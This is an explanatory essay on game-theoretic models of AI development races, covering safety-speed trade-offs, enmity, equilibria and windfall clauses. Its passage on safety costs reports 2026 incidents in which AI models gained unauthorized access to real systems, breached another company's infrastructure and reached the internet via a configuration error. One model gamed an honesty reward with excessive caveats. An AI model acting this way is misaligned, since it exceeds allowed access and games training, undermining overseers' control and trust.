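# Winner-take-all payoffs and safety cutting in formal models of AI races

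## What a model of an AI race contains

A formal model of an AI race is a simplified mathematical game in which several developers compete to build a very powerful AI first. Researchers specify who competes, what each competitor can choose, and what it stands to gain or lose. They then work out what competitors would do if each pursued its own interests. They usually want to know how much safety the competitors would give up in the race.

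Most of the models share a few parts. Two or more teams, which may be companies or states, compete for a prize that goes to whoever finishes first. In the extreme case, winner-take-all, the other teams get nothing. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no care) to 1 (full care). More care makes a team slower or less likely to finish first, an assumption called the safety-speed trade-off. Too little care may cause a disaster, which in most of the models destroys the value of the race for every team, not only the one at fault. Most later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which each team has a capability, c, and the team with the highest c − s wins.

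### Equilibrium in a two-team race

The remaining part is a rule for predicting what the teams will choose. The usual rule is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

In a simple example, two equally capable teams, A and B, each choose whether to take care or hurry. A careful team's AI never causes a disaster, while a hurried team's AI has a 30% chance of causing one. If both teams make the same choice, each has an even chance of arriving first. If only one hurries, it always arrives first. A team gets 1 if it arrives first and its AI causes no disaster, and 0 otherwise. The table gives the expected payoffs, with A's first.

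| | B takes care | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.7 |
| A hurries | 0.7, 0 | 0.35, 0.35 |

Mutual haste is an equilibrium, because a team that switches to care on its own lowers its payoff from 0.35 to 0. Both teams would do better under mutual care, where each gets 0.5 and the chance of disaster drops from 30% to zero. But mutual care is not an equilibrium, because either team could then raise its payoff to 0.7 by hurrying.

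Now suppose that second place behind a safe AI is worth 0.6. If both teams are careful, each gets 0.8 on average, which is more than the 0.7 from hurrying alone, so mutual care becomes an equilibrium. Mutual haste is still an equilibrium too. It gives each team 0.56 on average, while a team that turned careful alone would get 0.42, because its rival would win and still run the 30% risk. More generally, let second place be worth v and let a hurried AI be safe with probability s. When both teams are careful, one gains by hurrying alone only if s is greater than (1 + v)/2, but mutual haste is an equilibrium for every v below 1. When both equilibria exist, the outcome depends on what each team expects the other to do.

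In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from that exchange. In its model, a firm keeps developing whatever its rival does as long as the risk is low relative to the profit from continuing. Once the risk is high, the firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops.

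Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach an equilibrium gradually, with each team cutting its safety a little in response to the other's cuts until neither gains from cutting further. They calculate the equilibrium directly, without modeling these steps.

### Patent races, contests and arms races

Most of this machinery predates the worry about AI, and economists built much of it in the 1970s and 1980s to study firms competing for a patent. In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), identical firms each spend a sum x on research and finish at a random date, and the first to finish takes the whole prize. If h(x) is the rate at which spending x produces a discovery, a firm's chance of being first is its own h(x) divided by the total for all firms. Adding firms brings the discovery forward even though each firm then spends less. For any fixed number of firms, each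 also spends more than would be best for all of them together, because it ignores how its effort reduces the others' chances. Dasgupta and Stiglitz's *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (1980) likewise found that competition can produce "excessively fast research", but with too little risk-taking. Risk-taking there meant a laboratory gambling on its own project, not endangering outsiders.

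In 1983 Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, objected that models like Loury's do not really describe a race, because past research has no effect on a firm's present chance of discovery and so nobody can pull ahead. When they let experience accumulate, they found that an arbitrarily small head start could end the competition. A follower with no way to overtake foresees that it will have to give up later, so it drops out at once to save money. A follower has more reason to stay in if research passes through several stages, or if each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay, because it may then leapfrog the leader. Firms that are nearly level then compete hard. A large prize for coming first therefore does not produce a fierce race unless the follower has some hope of getting in front.

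Contest theory provided a more general way to relate effort to winning. In 1980, the economist Gordon Tullock proposed a contest success function, a formula that converts competitors' efforts into their chances of winning. In its simplest form, each competitor's chance equals their share of total effort, much like Loury's ratio. The economist Jack Hirshleifer used such formulas to study armed conflict. In their main example, Fudenberg and Koh use a descendant of Tullock's formula to divide profits.

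The idea of treating the teams as states comes from the study of arms races, as does the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself alarm its rivals, who respond in kind, leaving all of them less secure. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply this thinking to the United States and China. They see three dangers: a state that races may lose, the race may start a war, and humanity may lose control of the AI. Neither Armstrong and colleagues nor Fudenberg and Koh include war in their models, where the technology is the only source of disaster.

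This disaster is the main addition to the older theory of patent races. The loser of a patent race has wasted its research budget, but the winner's haste does not otherwise hurt it. In an AI race, a careless winner can ruin the loser as well as itself. Every team therefore has a selfish reason for care that patent racers lack, since a disaster would wipe out its own prize. But each team weighs only its own stake and ignores the part of the risk that falls on everyone else (the hazard externality). Fudenberg and Koh therefore ask how far firms push the technology before they stop, whereas patent-race theorists asked how quickly firms innovate and which of them stay in the race.

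### Takeoff and the winner-take-all prize

AI has no equivalent of patent law, which gives the first inventor much more than the second, so the case for a winner-take-all prize usually rests on a forecast about takeoff. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, and a fast takeoff lasts months or less. The most commonly proposed mechanism is a feedback loop in which AI systems take over AI research and build better systems, which then do the research faster still. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this are arguably already visible in coding agents' role in AI engineering, but they note that others doubt the whole idea.

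The faster AI improves, the larger the gap in capability that a given lead in time produces. Suppose one team is three months ahead. If AI capability, on some measure, doubles every year, the leader's AI is about 19% more capable than its rival's. If it doubles every month, the leader's AI is eight times as capable. A large enough gap might give the leader what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), called a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority great enough to dominate the world. Second place would then be worth nothing, or less than nothing if the winner were hostile.

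An expected fast takeoff suggests a winner-take-all prize but doesn't guarantee one, because the takeoff must open a wide gap in practical power and that gap must last. Sceptics of the first condition, cited by Rendall and colleagues, point out that even brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production. On the second, the political scientist James Fearon argues that rivals could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome, and others expect espionage to erode any lead.

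The teams' behaviour, though, depends on what they believe. A government that expects a decisive advantage has a reason to race for it whether or not the advantage exists. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

### Does safety cost speed?

The models depend heavily on a trade-off between safety and speed, because a race would give a team no reason to cut safety work if that work didn't slow it down. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) states the common view that races push developers to deploy systems before testing them adequately. The trade-off is open to the objection that much safety work also improves the product.

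Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contains evidence for both positions. The company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. In April 2026 it froze all changes to its production training tasks for about a month. Its staff flagged more than 10% of the tasks during that time, some because models could collect the reward by cheating and others because the tasks were broken or misconfigured. A broken task teaches a model little of use, so part of this repair would have been worth doing for commercial reasons alone. In February the company had also discarded three days of training on its model Mythos Preview, after the model learned, among other tricks, to earn a reward meant for honesty by adding too many caveats to its answers, a habit that customers presumably do not want either.

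Other measures took time away from building more capable systems. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. In the summer, after its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests, it paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks.

Over the same summer, several OpenAI models breached the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test, and a forthcoming model, Astra, showed early signs of a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for deployment and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. The company estimated that its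 new monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models, and it wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". It paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had reported in August that differing safety policies might put OpenAI and Anthropic on different release schedules.

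These accounts of sacrifice come from the companies themselves, and both were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. Fortune (2026) observed that they now appeared to be competing to show more concern for safety. If investors, customers or regulators reward visible safety efforts, some of those efforts help a team win. The pauses also followed containment failures, and better security earlier might have saved those weeks. Over a long race, the trade-off between safety and speed may therefore be weaker than it looks at any given moment. It is probably stronger near the finish, because a team has no time left to recover what it invests in safety. A model in which each team sets its safety level once cannot capture that difference.

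The objection narrows the assumption but doesn't refute it. A well-run team will do safety work that makes commercial sense whether or not it has rivals. The trade-off applies only to further safety work, where safety and speed, as Anthropic puts it, "are in tension". In a model, s = 0 could stand for the level of care a team would choose for commercial reasons alone. Teams would still be under pressure to cut safety, but s = 0 would no longer mean certain disaster, as it does for Armstrong and colleagues, so their disaster probabilities would be too high.

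### What such a model can establish

A race model shows which choices are in equilibrium if teams have particular payoffs, options and information. This is useful because intuition about races is unreliable. In the two-team example above, a higher payoff for second place made mutual care stable but did not remove the hasty equilibrium, which is easy to overlook without doing the calculation. A model can also show whether teams take more or less care when the prize grows or another competitor enters.

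A model of an AI race cannot show how likely a disaster is. The 30% in the example appears in the result only because it was assumed. Armstrong and colleagues openly assume a probability of disaster that rises as the winner takes fewer precautions, and Fudenberg and Koh likewise begin with a known rate of danger for each level of technology. The resulting percentages are useful for comparing cases within the same model, but not as forecasts.

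Mathematics alone also cannot confirm that real teams face the incentives in the model. Armstrong and colleagues say they left out, among other things, vague knowledge of capabilities, unequal hostility between teams and a gradual path to the outcome, but they judge their simple version "enough to gain useful insights". Fudenberg and Koh point out that a static model this simple cannot address whether one team can see that another has stopped. If a result disappears when such a feature is added, it probably came from the simplification. A result that holds in several differently built models deserves more trust, although models that all assume the same safety-speed trade-off would also share any error in it.

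## The first model: why rational teams cut safety

Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose any level of safety from none to full, so their model can show how much safety a team will give up, which a game with only a safe and an unsafe option cannot. Teams also differ in ability, so a small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning without guaranteeing victory.

### The rules of the race

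Each of the n teams has a capability, c, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and µ and does not depend on the other teams' capabilities. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) describe capability as how quickly a team could build the AI, given its talent, money and other resources, if it took no precautions. The team with the highest score, c − s, where s is its level of safety, builds the AI first.

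Suppose a team with capability 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.6, while its only rival has capability 0.5 and chooses 0.1. The scores are 0.2 and 0.4, so the less able team wins because it took less care. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI causes no disaster, so the chance of a disaster here is 90%.

A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI is safe. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e (enmity) is the amount a team loses when a rival succeeds. After a disaster, every team gets 0. At e = 1 the race is strictly winner-take-all, because a team that loses to a safe rival also gets 0. The disaster could be human extinction, but Bova and colleagues point out that an accident that led to a complete ban on the technology would also leave every team with nothing.

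The capability weight, µ, is the largest possible gap in ability between teams, measured in the same points as safety. Going from no care to full care lowers a team's score by one point. If µ is 2, a fully careful team can still beat a completely reckless one if its capability is more than one point higher. If µ is 0.1, no difference in ability could make up for that much care.

In the simplest version of the game, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in AI research when they wrote, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, consider this level of knowledge a lower bound on what real states know. The 2013 paper also covers teams that know their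 own capability or everyone's, and the risk in those cases is never lower than when teams know no one's.

### What a small cut gains and costs

Since the teams know nothing that distinguishes them from one another, Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium in which all of them choose the same safety level, s. Each team then wins with probability 1/n. To find s, suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, while the others keep theirs at s.

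The cut raises the team's score by ε, which changes the result only if the team would otherwise have finished less than ε behind its best rival. This means its capability must lie in a strip of width ε just below the best rival's. A capability is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of width µ, so the chance of this is ε/µ.

In those cases the team wins a race it would have lost. Losing would have been worth (1 − e)s on average, because the rival's AI would have been safe with probability s. Winning is worth about s. The difference is se, and multiplying it by the chance of such a case, ε/µ, gives an expected gain of εse/µ.

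Cutting safety harms the team in the races it would have won anyway. It had a 1/n chance of winning, and its AI is now less likely to be safe by ε, so the expected harm is ε/n. If the team loses the race, its own safety level has no effect on the outcome.

A team gains by cutting further as long as εse/µ is greater than ε/n. At the equilibrium the two are equal, which gives

s = µ/(en).

If µ is at least as large as en, the formula gives 1 or more, and the teams choose full safety. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). These results apply to two or more teams, since a team without rivals has no reason to cut safety.

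The gain from cutting safety shrinks as s falls, while the loss stays the same, so the teams usually stop before they reach zero. Take two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1. If both start at full safety, one that cuts its safety by 0.01 gains about 0.01 in expected payoff from winning more often and loses only 0.005 from causing more disasters. As both teams cut, winning becomes worth less because the winner is more likely to cause a disaster. At s = 0.5, the gain from another cut of 0.01 has fallen to 0.005, and neither team has a reason to cut further. Each then has an expected payoff of 0.25. A team that went down to 0.4 alone would win about 60% of the time, but its expected payoff would drop to 0.238. Going up to 0.6 alone would reduce it to 0.243.

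Bostrom restated the model in *Superintelligence*, where he suggested that a race might push precautions to the minimum. *Superintelligence 28*, notes for an online reading group on the book, contains an objection similar to this calculation: a team that spends nothing on safety would often accept a lower chance of winning in return for a better prize.

The teams still do worse by their own standards than if both had been fully careful. Each wins half the time in either case, but the prize now survives only half the time, so each team's expected payoff is 0.25 instead of 0.5. A cut can raise one team's chance of winning only by lowering another's, so when every team cuts by the same amount, none gets ahead. Armstrong and colleagues write that each team takes "the correct amount of safety precautions", but this is correct only in the sense that the choices form a Nash equilibrium.

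The hazard externality falls on rivals only when e is below 1, because only then do they value a safe defeat more than a disaster. People outside the race have no payoffs in the model, so a disaster that would kill them affects the teams' choices only through the prize the winner would lose.

### The number of teams and the weight of capability

With µ = 1, the formula gives these results:

| Teams | Enmity | Safety level | Probability of disaster |
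|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because each team has less to lose by cutting safety. A team's cut can cause a disaster only if that team wins, and one of five equal teams wins only a fifth of the time. The gain from the cut does not shrink in the same way, because the chance of being just behind the best rival is ε/µ however many rivals there are. Enmity and the number of teams affect the risk only through their product, so four teams with e = 0.5 run the same risk as two with e = 1.

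The zero risk in the table is fragile because two teams with e = 0.5 are exactly at the point where full safety becomes an equilibrium. A third team would raise the risk to 33%. The zero also depends on the model's scale, on which s = 1 means perfect safety, and real developers may have no way to achieve that.

The claim that more competitors mean more danger is less secure than the formula makes it look, because the effect of extra teams depends on the assumption that capability is uniformly distributed. Suppose capability instead follows an exponential distribution, so that very able teams are possible but increasingly rare. With many rivals, the best of them is probably so able that another team is unlikely to be just behind. The gain and the loss from a small cut in safety are then both proportional to 1/n, so the number of teams no longer affects the result. Armstrong and colleagues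 also found an exception that keeps the uniform distribution. If each team knows its own capability, extra teams reduce the risk when µ is high.

Risk falls as µ rises, because cutting safety then improves a team's chance of winning by less. If one of two otherwise equal teams lowers its safety by 0.05, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 88% when µ is 0.1, but only to 55% when µ is 1 and 52% when µ is 2. For two teams with enmity e = 1, the probability of disaster is 95% when µ is 0.1, 50% when µ is 1, and zero when µ is 2 or more. With five teams and the same enmity, µ would have to reach 5 for that probability to be zero.

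At µ = 0 all the teams are equally able, so a team can take the whole prize by choosing a safety level slightly below the others', much as a shop can take all its competitor's customers by charging a penny less. The undercutting stops only at zero safety. A team that then raised its safety level would lose to a rival whose AI was certain to cause a disaster, so it would gain nothing. Zero safety is therefore an equilibrium, and it is the only one if the teams care at all who wins.

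Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone can do much about µ, since the technology largely determines it. They suggest steering research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage. The formula also implies that if full care lowered a team's score by half a point instead of a whole one, the equilibrium safety level would double, up to the maximum of 1, just as it would if µ doubled. A safety technique that every team can adopt without losing much time would therefore make the race safer even if the teams remained as hostile as before.

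### The assumptions behind the result

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher whose comments appear in *Superintelligence 28*, thought the model was probably too simple to fit reality and was mainly useful for probing assumptions and inspiring richer models. Later researchers have used it in much this way. Some of its simplifications make the race look more dangerous, while others make it look safer.

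In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a strong assumption because it leaves no room for luck in research. They add luck to the model, so that a lower-scoring team can still come first. A small cut in safety then improves a team's chance of winning by less, and teams that know nobody's capability take more care than they would without luck, unless they were already fully careful. As the luck disappears, the two-team result returns to µ/(2e), the same as in the original model. The 2013 result is therefore an extreme case, and it probably overstates the danger by leaving out luck.

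The model probably understates the danger in another way, because only the winner's safety counts. Armstrong and colleagues defend this by defining a team as the winner if its careless AI causes a disaster before anyone else finishes. That definition does not cover accidents during development. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that real races often involve a series of tests. The United States, for example, failed to launch a satellite in December 1957 and succeeded soon afterwards. When they let the loser's precautions affect the risk as well, the teams in the model took less care. For two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, giving both teams' precautions equal weight lowers the equilibrium safety level from 0.5 to 0.25 and raises the risk from 50% to 75%. A winner's own precautions then affect only half the danger to its prize, so each team has less reason to take them.

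The model also assumes that all teams have the same enmity, but the risk depends on how enmity is distributed as well as on its average. Suppose µ is 1 and there are two teams, one with e = 1 and the other with e = 0, so that the second doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe. The hostile team then chooses a safety level of about 0.82, the other chooses 1, and the probability of disaster is about 12%. If both teams had the average enmity of 0.5, there would be no risk. Even the team with no enmity will cut its safety if its rival is careless enough. Against a rival with a safety level of 0.4, its best choice is about 0.73, because full care would too often let the more dangerous team win.

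The model also fixes each team's budget, so in the score c − s a team can add safety only by giving up speed. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, object that developers buy much of their capability in markets for staff and computing power. In their model, each team chooses how much computing power to buy and how to divide it between safety and performance. When the teams are identical, cheaper computing power can make the race safer, but it makes the race more dangerous if improving a system's performance makes it sufficiently harder to make safe. A smaller subsidy to a single team can also increase the risk, while a very large one can bring it close to zero because the team can stay ahead of its rivals while maintaining a high level of safety. Both findings hold whether only the winner or every team can cause a disaster, so they don't depend on how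 the 2013 model treats losers.

The model also simplifies by assuming that each team chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to what the others do. A real developer could become more careful halfway through, for example after an alarming test, or could threaten to speed up if a rival did. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms set their speed at every moment, anywhere from a complete pause to a full race. Both may then hold back now because of the prospect of a mutual race later. But if the risk is low and the firms discount future profits in a particular way, the only equilibrium for two firms that start level is to race forever.

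The single choice is also made on a continuous scale, which is one reason the formula gives only one answer. In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) have two states choose between pausing (s = 1) and racing at a safety level of 0.85, which they argue is closer to how governments decide. They also let a disaster be much worse than losing, whereas the 2013 model treats the two as equally bad at e = 1. With both changes, they find two possibilities that they say the original model lacks. In some situations, a mutual pause and a mutual race are each stable, so the outcome depends on trust. In others, the leader pauses and the weaker state races to catch up.

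### No measure of takeoff speed

The 2013 model has no parameter for takeoff speed. Its scores rank the teams but don't indicate when the AI will arrive. If every team's capability rose by the same amount, the same team would win with the same level of safety, so the model gives the same result for an AI that arrives next year as for one that arrives in thirty years. It also doesn't describe what the AI does after it arrives. Armstrong and colleagues only assume that the first AI will be very powerful and transformative, which justifies a large prize for the winner.

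To draw a lesson about takeoff from this model, we therefore have to assume which part of it a faster takeoff would change. The obvious candidate is enmity, since second place may be worth less if the leader pulls far ahead. With two teams and µ = 1, raising e from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk from zero to 50%. But faster progress might also widen the gaps in capability between teams relative to how much capability a team gives up to be safe. If µ rose from 1 to 2 at the same time, both teams would still choose full safety and the risk would stay at zero. The formula doesn't determine which of these changes would be larger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) instead builds the takeoff period into its model.

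## How bad it is to lose: the prize and enmity

Enmity, e, measures a team's loss when a rival succeeds safely, as a fraction of the distance between the team's best and worst outcomes:

e = (value of winning − value of a rival's safe success) / (value of winning − value of a disaster)

A team that values winning at 100, a rival's safe success at 60 and a disaster at 0 has an enmity of 0.4.

Enmity is also the greatest risk of disaster a team would accept to win rather than let a perfectly safe rival win. On the scale Armstrong and colleagues use, winning at safety level s is worth s on average, and conceding to such a rival is worth 1 − e. A team with e = 0.4 would therefore rather win with a 39% risk of disaster than concede, but would concede at 41%. This interpretation makes it easier to judge whether a proposed value of e is plausible.

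### Hostility and the size of the prize

Emery-Xu and colleagues give two reasons why e might be high. One is existing hostility. The United States set aside some safety concerns about the atomic bomb because it feared that Germany would build one first, and it would presumably have taken less risk if its rival had been Britain. The other reason is the power of the technology. A state that comes second in developing a new fighter jet loses little, so it is unlikely to cut safety much even against a bitter rival. If the technology would transform the balance of power, the state that comes second loses a lot, whoever wins.

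The models combine these two reasons in a single number, enmity. If the team in the example above comes to hate its rival and values the rival's success at 20 instead of 60, its enmity rises from 0.4 to 0.8. Enmity also rises to 0.8 if the teams remain friends but the technology turns out to be more powerful, so that winning is worth 300 while second place is still worth 60. For two such teams with µ = 1, the formula s = µ/(en) gives full safety at e = 0.4 and a 37.5% probability of disaster at e = 0.8, whichever change caused the increase.

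In these models, a team that believes the prize is winner-take-all, rightly or wrongly, behaves like a team that hates its rivals. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) say enmity can equally be read as a measure of how desperate a team is to win. They expect most states to have other technologies or sources of strategic advantage to turn to, which would limit that desperation.

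A more powerful technology does not always raise enmity (e), because it may also make a disaster worse. If winning is worth 300 and second place 60, but a disaster now means extinction and the team values that at −900, enmity is only 0.2. Enmity rises only if the gap between first and second place grows proportionally faster than the gap between winning and disaster.

### What an enmity of 1 implies

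At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. If the disaster is a ban on the technology or the collapse of an industry, a company might well feel this way, since it would be ruined in either case. If the disaster is human extinction, the team would accept almost any chance of killing everyone to avoid coming second. A team with e = 1 would also gain nothing from a safer rival, so it would have no selfish reason to give that rival a safety technique.

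If enmity (e) is above 1, a team would rather see a disaster than see its rival win. Armstrong and colleagues note that enmity this strong is possible but leave it outside their paper. Under their formula, two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1.5 would choose a safety level of 0.33, which means a 67% risk of disaster. That probably understates the danger, because each team would also benefit from sabotaging the other's safety work, which the model doesn't allow.

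Taken literally, some public claims about AI races imply values of e near 1. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that in the race with China "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Vladimir Putin's remark in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world". For a government that regards foreign rule as equivalent to destruction, his claim also implies an e close to 1. Trump's slogan that whoever wins AI wins gives the whole prize to the winner, but it doesn't imply an e near 1, because a loser that gets none of the prize may still be much better off than after a disaster.

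Few people would defend a value of e near 1 once they considered what it means. At e = 0.9, a government would rather run an 89% risk of extinction than see a rival succeed safely. Stafford and colleagues limit their analysis to e below 1 and point out that the leaders of two rival states might both prefer the other's global dominance to the destruction of both. If the loss from victory to extinction is ten times the loss from victory to defeat, e is 0.1. With µ = 1 and no team knowing anyone's capability, the formula then predicts that up to ten teams would take full care. Low enmity is not enough to make every race safe, though. If µ were also 0.1, two such teams would run a 50% risk.

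People who fear permanent domination reply that survival isn't the only thing that matters. A dictatorship with a safe and obedient superintelligence might never face a successful revolt or a serious foreign rival, so its subjects might never get a chance to recover. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord counts an unrecoverable dystopia as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction. On this view, a rival's safe success could be almost as bad as a disaster.

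This is a serious reply, but it justifies a very high e only if domination is likely and permanent. Suppose a government sees a 30% chance that its rival would establish a tyranny as bad as extinction, and otherwise values second place at 0.9. Second place is then worth 0.63 on average, so e is 0.37. That is high enough to cause dangerous safety cuts in some races, but the government is still far from indifferent between defeat and extinction. The model also depends on the decision-maker's values. A ruler who expects to lose his power or his life if defeated may have a much higher e than the people he rules.

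### Racing from behind

Stafford and colleagues replace the 2013 model's single choice with a series of decisions, in which two states can deploy a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. Their paper is a preliminary draft, but its setup makes it possible to study how enmity affects a state that is behind.

Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which both can see. In every period, each has the same chance of moving up a level. A state at level 3 can deploy the technology safely and win. A state at level 2 can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The stronger version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state at level 1 can only wait or deploy its only version, which it understands poorly. If an attempt fails harmlessly, the race continues. The payoffs are 0 for winning,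 −e for losing to a safe rival and −1 for a disaster. This is the 2013 model's scale shifted down by 1.

Suppose a laggard is sure to lose if it waits, while deploying now has a 50% chance of ending the race, including a 20% chance of disaster. This example ignores what the leader does in the meantime. Deploying halves the laggard's expected loss, which is worth 0.5e, but adds a 0.2 risk of the worst outcome, so the laggard should deploy only if e is greater than 0.4.

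The full model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* has the same pattern. A laggard waits to deploy until it has caught up if enmity is only moderate or its own technology is weak. If it catches up, both states typically deploy the weaker version, so a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader. The laggard deploys while still behind if enmity is high and its technology has a reasonable chance of working. In that case, catching up reduces the danger, because the former laggard can get the same performance from a version it understands better.

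A laggard gambles only if it has both enough enmity toward the leader and good enough technology. Two tied states may also be willing to wait until one of them can deploy safely. Each then has an even chance of winning, so it expects to lose e/2. Deploying the weaker version early is worthwhile only if e/2, multiplied by the chance that the attempt ends the race, exceeds the chance that it causes a disaster. If those chances are 12% and 1%, the tied states wait as long as e is no higher than about 0.17.

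Enmity also affects whether safety research helps. In one of the paper's numerical examples, with e = 0.3, neither state deploys while one is behind if the most powerful version available has a disaster risk above about 20%. If that risk is below about 17%, both deploy their most powerful version at every stage. Safety research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore end the states' restraint and could raise the overall chance of disaster. This is less likely between bitter enemies. They are more willing to deploy the dangerous version anyway, so making it safer is more likely to help.

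Stafford and colleagues find that higher enmity never reduces the risk in their model, whereas a smaller gap or a safer technology can raise or lower it. The results about laggards and safety research also hold when there are more than two states, and when a disaster harms only the state that caused it. But where several equilibria exist, they report the one with the least risk, so real states that fail to coordinate could face more. They are cautious about the apparent lesson that outsiders should help a desperate laggard catch up, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better.

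### States that mind a disaster less

The definition of e also includes the value of a disaster, which may differ between states. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that autocracies mind a disaster less than democracies do, partly because democracies tend to take more care to limit casualties in war. In their model, each state places its own value on a disaster, independently of its capability. If states mind a disaster less on average, the race never becomes safer and may become less safe. This holds whether states know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

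A state that minds a disaster less behaves as if it had more enmity. Suppose one state values winning at 1, a rival's safe success at 0.5 and a disaster at 0.5, while another values these outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0. The first state is no more hostile to its rival than the second, but by the definition above its enmity is 1 instead of 0.5.

A careful state also becomes less careful when it faces a careless one. In the 2013 game with µ = 1 and no information about capabilities, two states with e = 0.5 would both choose full safety. If the state that minds a disaster less replaces one of them, it chooses a safety level of about 0.68, and the remaining careful state drops to about 0.78. The risk of disaster rises from zero to 28%. With two careless states, it would be 50%.

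The careful state cuts its safety for two reasons. Losing is worse for it when the winner's AI is more likely to cause a disaster, so it has more to gain from winning. Its rival's haste also makes it less likely to win, so its own precautions are less likely to matter. But cutting safety makes its own AI more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a democracy likewise chooses less safety when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy.

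The mathematical result is better supported than its link to regime type. Avoiding casualties among one's own soldiers differs from avoiding a disaster that would harm everyone. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite a counterexample, the Manhattan Project, which was run by a democracy and kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. The mathematical result applies equally to any two teams that differ in how much they mind a disaster, including companies.

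### Making defeat less costly

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technologies and discoveries, agreeing on common aims, and merging teams into joint projects. Trust and common aims mainly reduce hostility. Sharing the technology makes coming second less bad, so it can help even if the teams still dislike each other.

A merger can reduce the risk of disaster in two ways, by lowering enmity and by reducing the number of teams. If four teams have e = 0.8 and µ = 1, and none knows any team's capability, including its own, the probability of disaster is 69%. If they merge into two teams and e stays at 0.8, the probability falls to 37.5%. If the mergers also reduce e to 0.4, both teams take full care. This calculation treats each merged team like any other and leaves out the danger of concentrating power in fewer hands. Armstrong and colleagues add that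 teams with better relations might agree to take more care than the Nash equilibrium would produce.

Companies could also reduce enmity by promising to share the prize. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI developers commit in advance to donate much of any extremely large profits to good causes. O'Keefe's group mainly wanted to distribute the benefits fairly, but Bova and colleagues added the clause to the 2013 model to see whether it would also make the race safer.

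In their version, the winner gives away a share τ of the prize. Firms may not value the donations as highly as profits of their own, so the model includes a donation enmity, w, which is 0 if a donation is as good as winning and 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. The clause changes the enmity that governs the firms' choices from e to

e(1 − τ)/(1 − τw).

With e = 0.5 and w = 0.3, a promise to donate half the prize reduces effective enmity to about 0.29. If the winner must donate all of it, effective enmity is zero. Every firm then receives 1 − w from a safe AI, whoever built it, so none has a reason to cut safety.

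The main example has two firms, with µ = 2 and e = 0.5. They decide whether to sign before they know anyone's capability, but learn everyone's when the race begins. Without a clause, the probability of disaster is about 23% and each firm's expected payoff is 0.58. If both pledge everything, the risk falls to zero and each gets 1 − w. Each firm therefore does better by signing if w is below about 0.42, which Bova and colleagues round to 0.4. With five firms the race is more dangerous and the limit rises to about 0.67. This limit is higher than e, so firms might sign even if they would rather see a rival win and keep the money than see it donated. The safety benefit depends on what the firms know. If they raced without knowing anyone's capability, the two firms in the main example would take full care without a clause.

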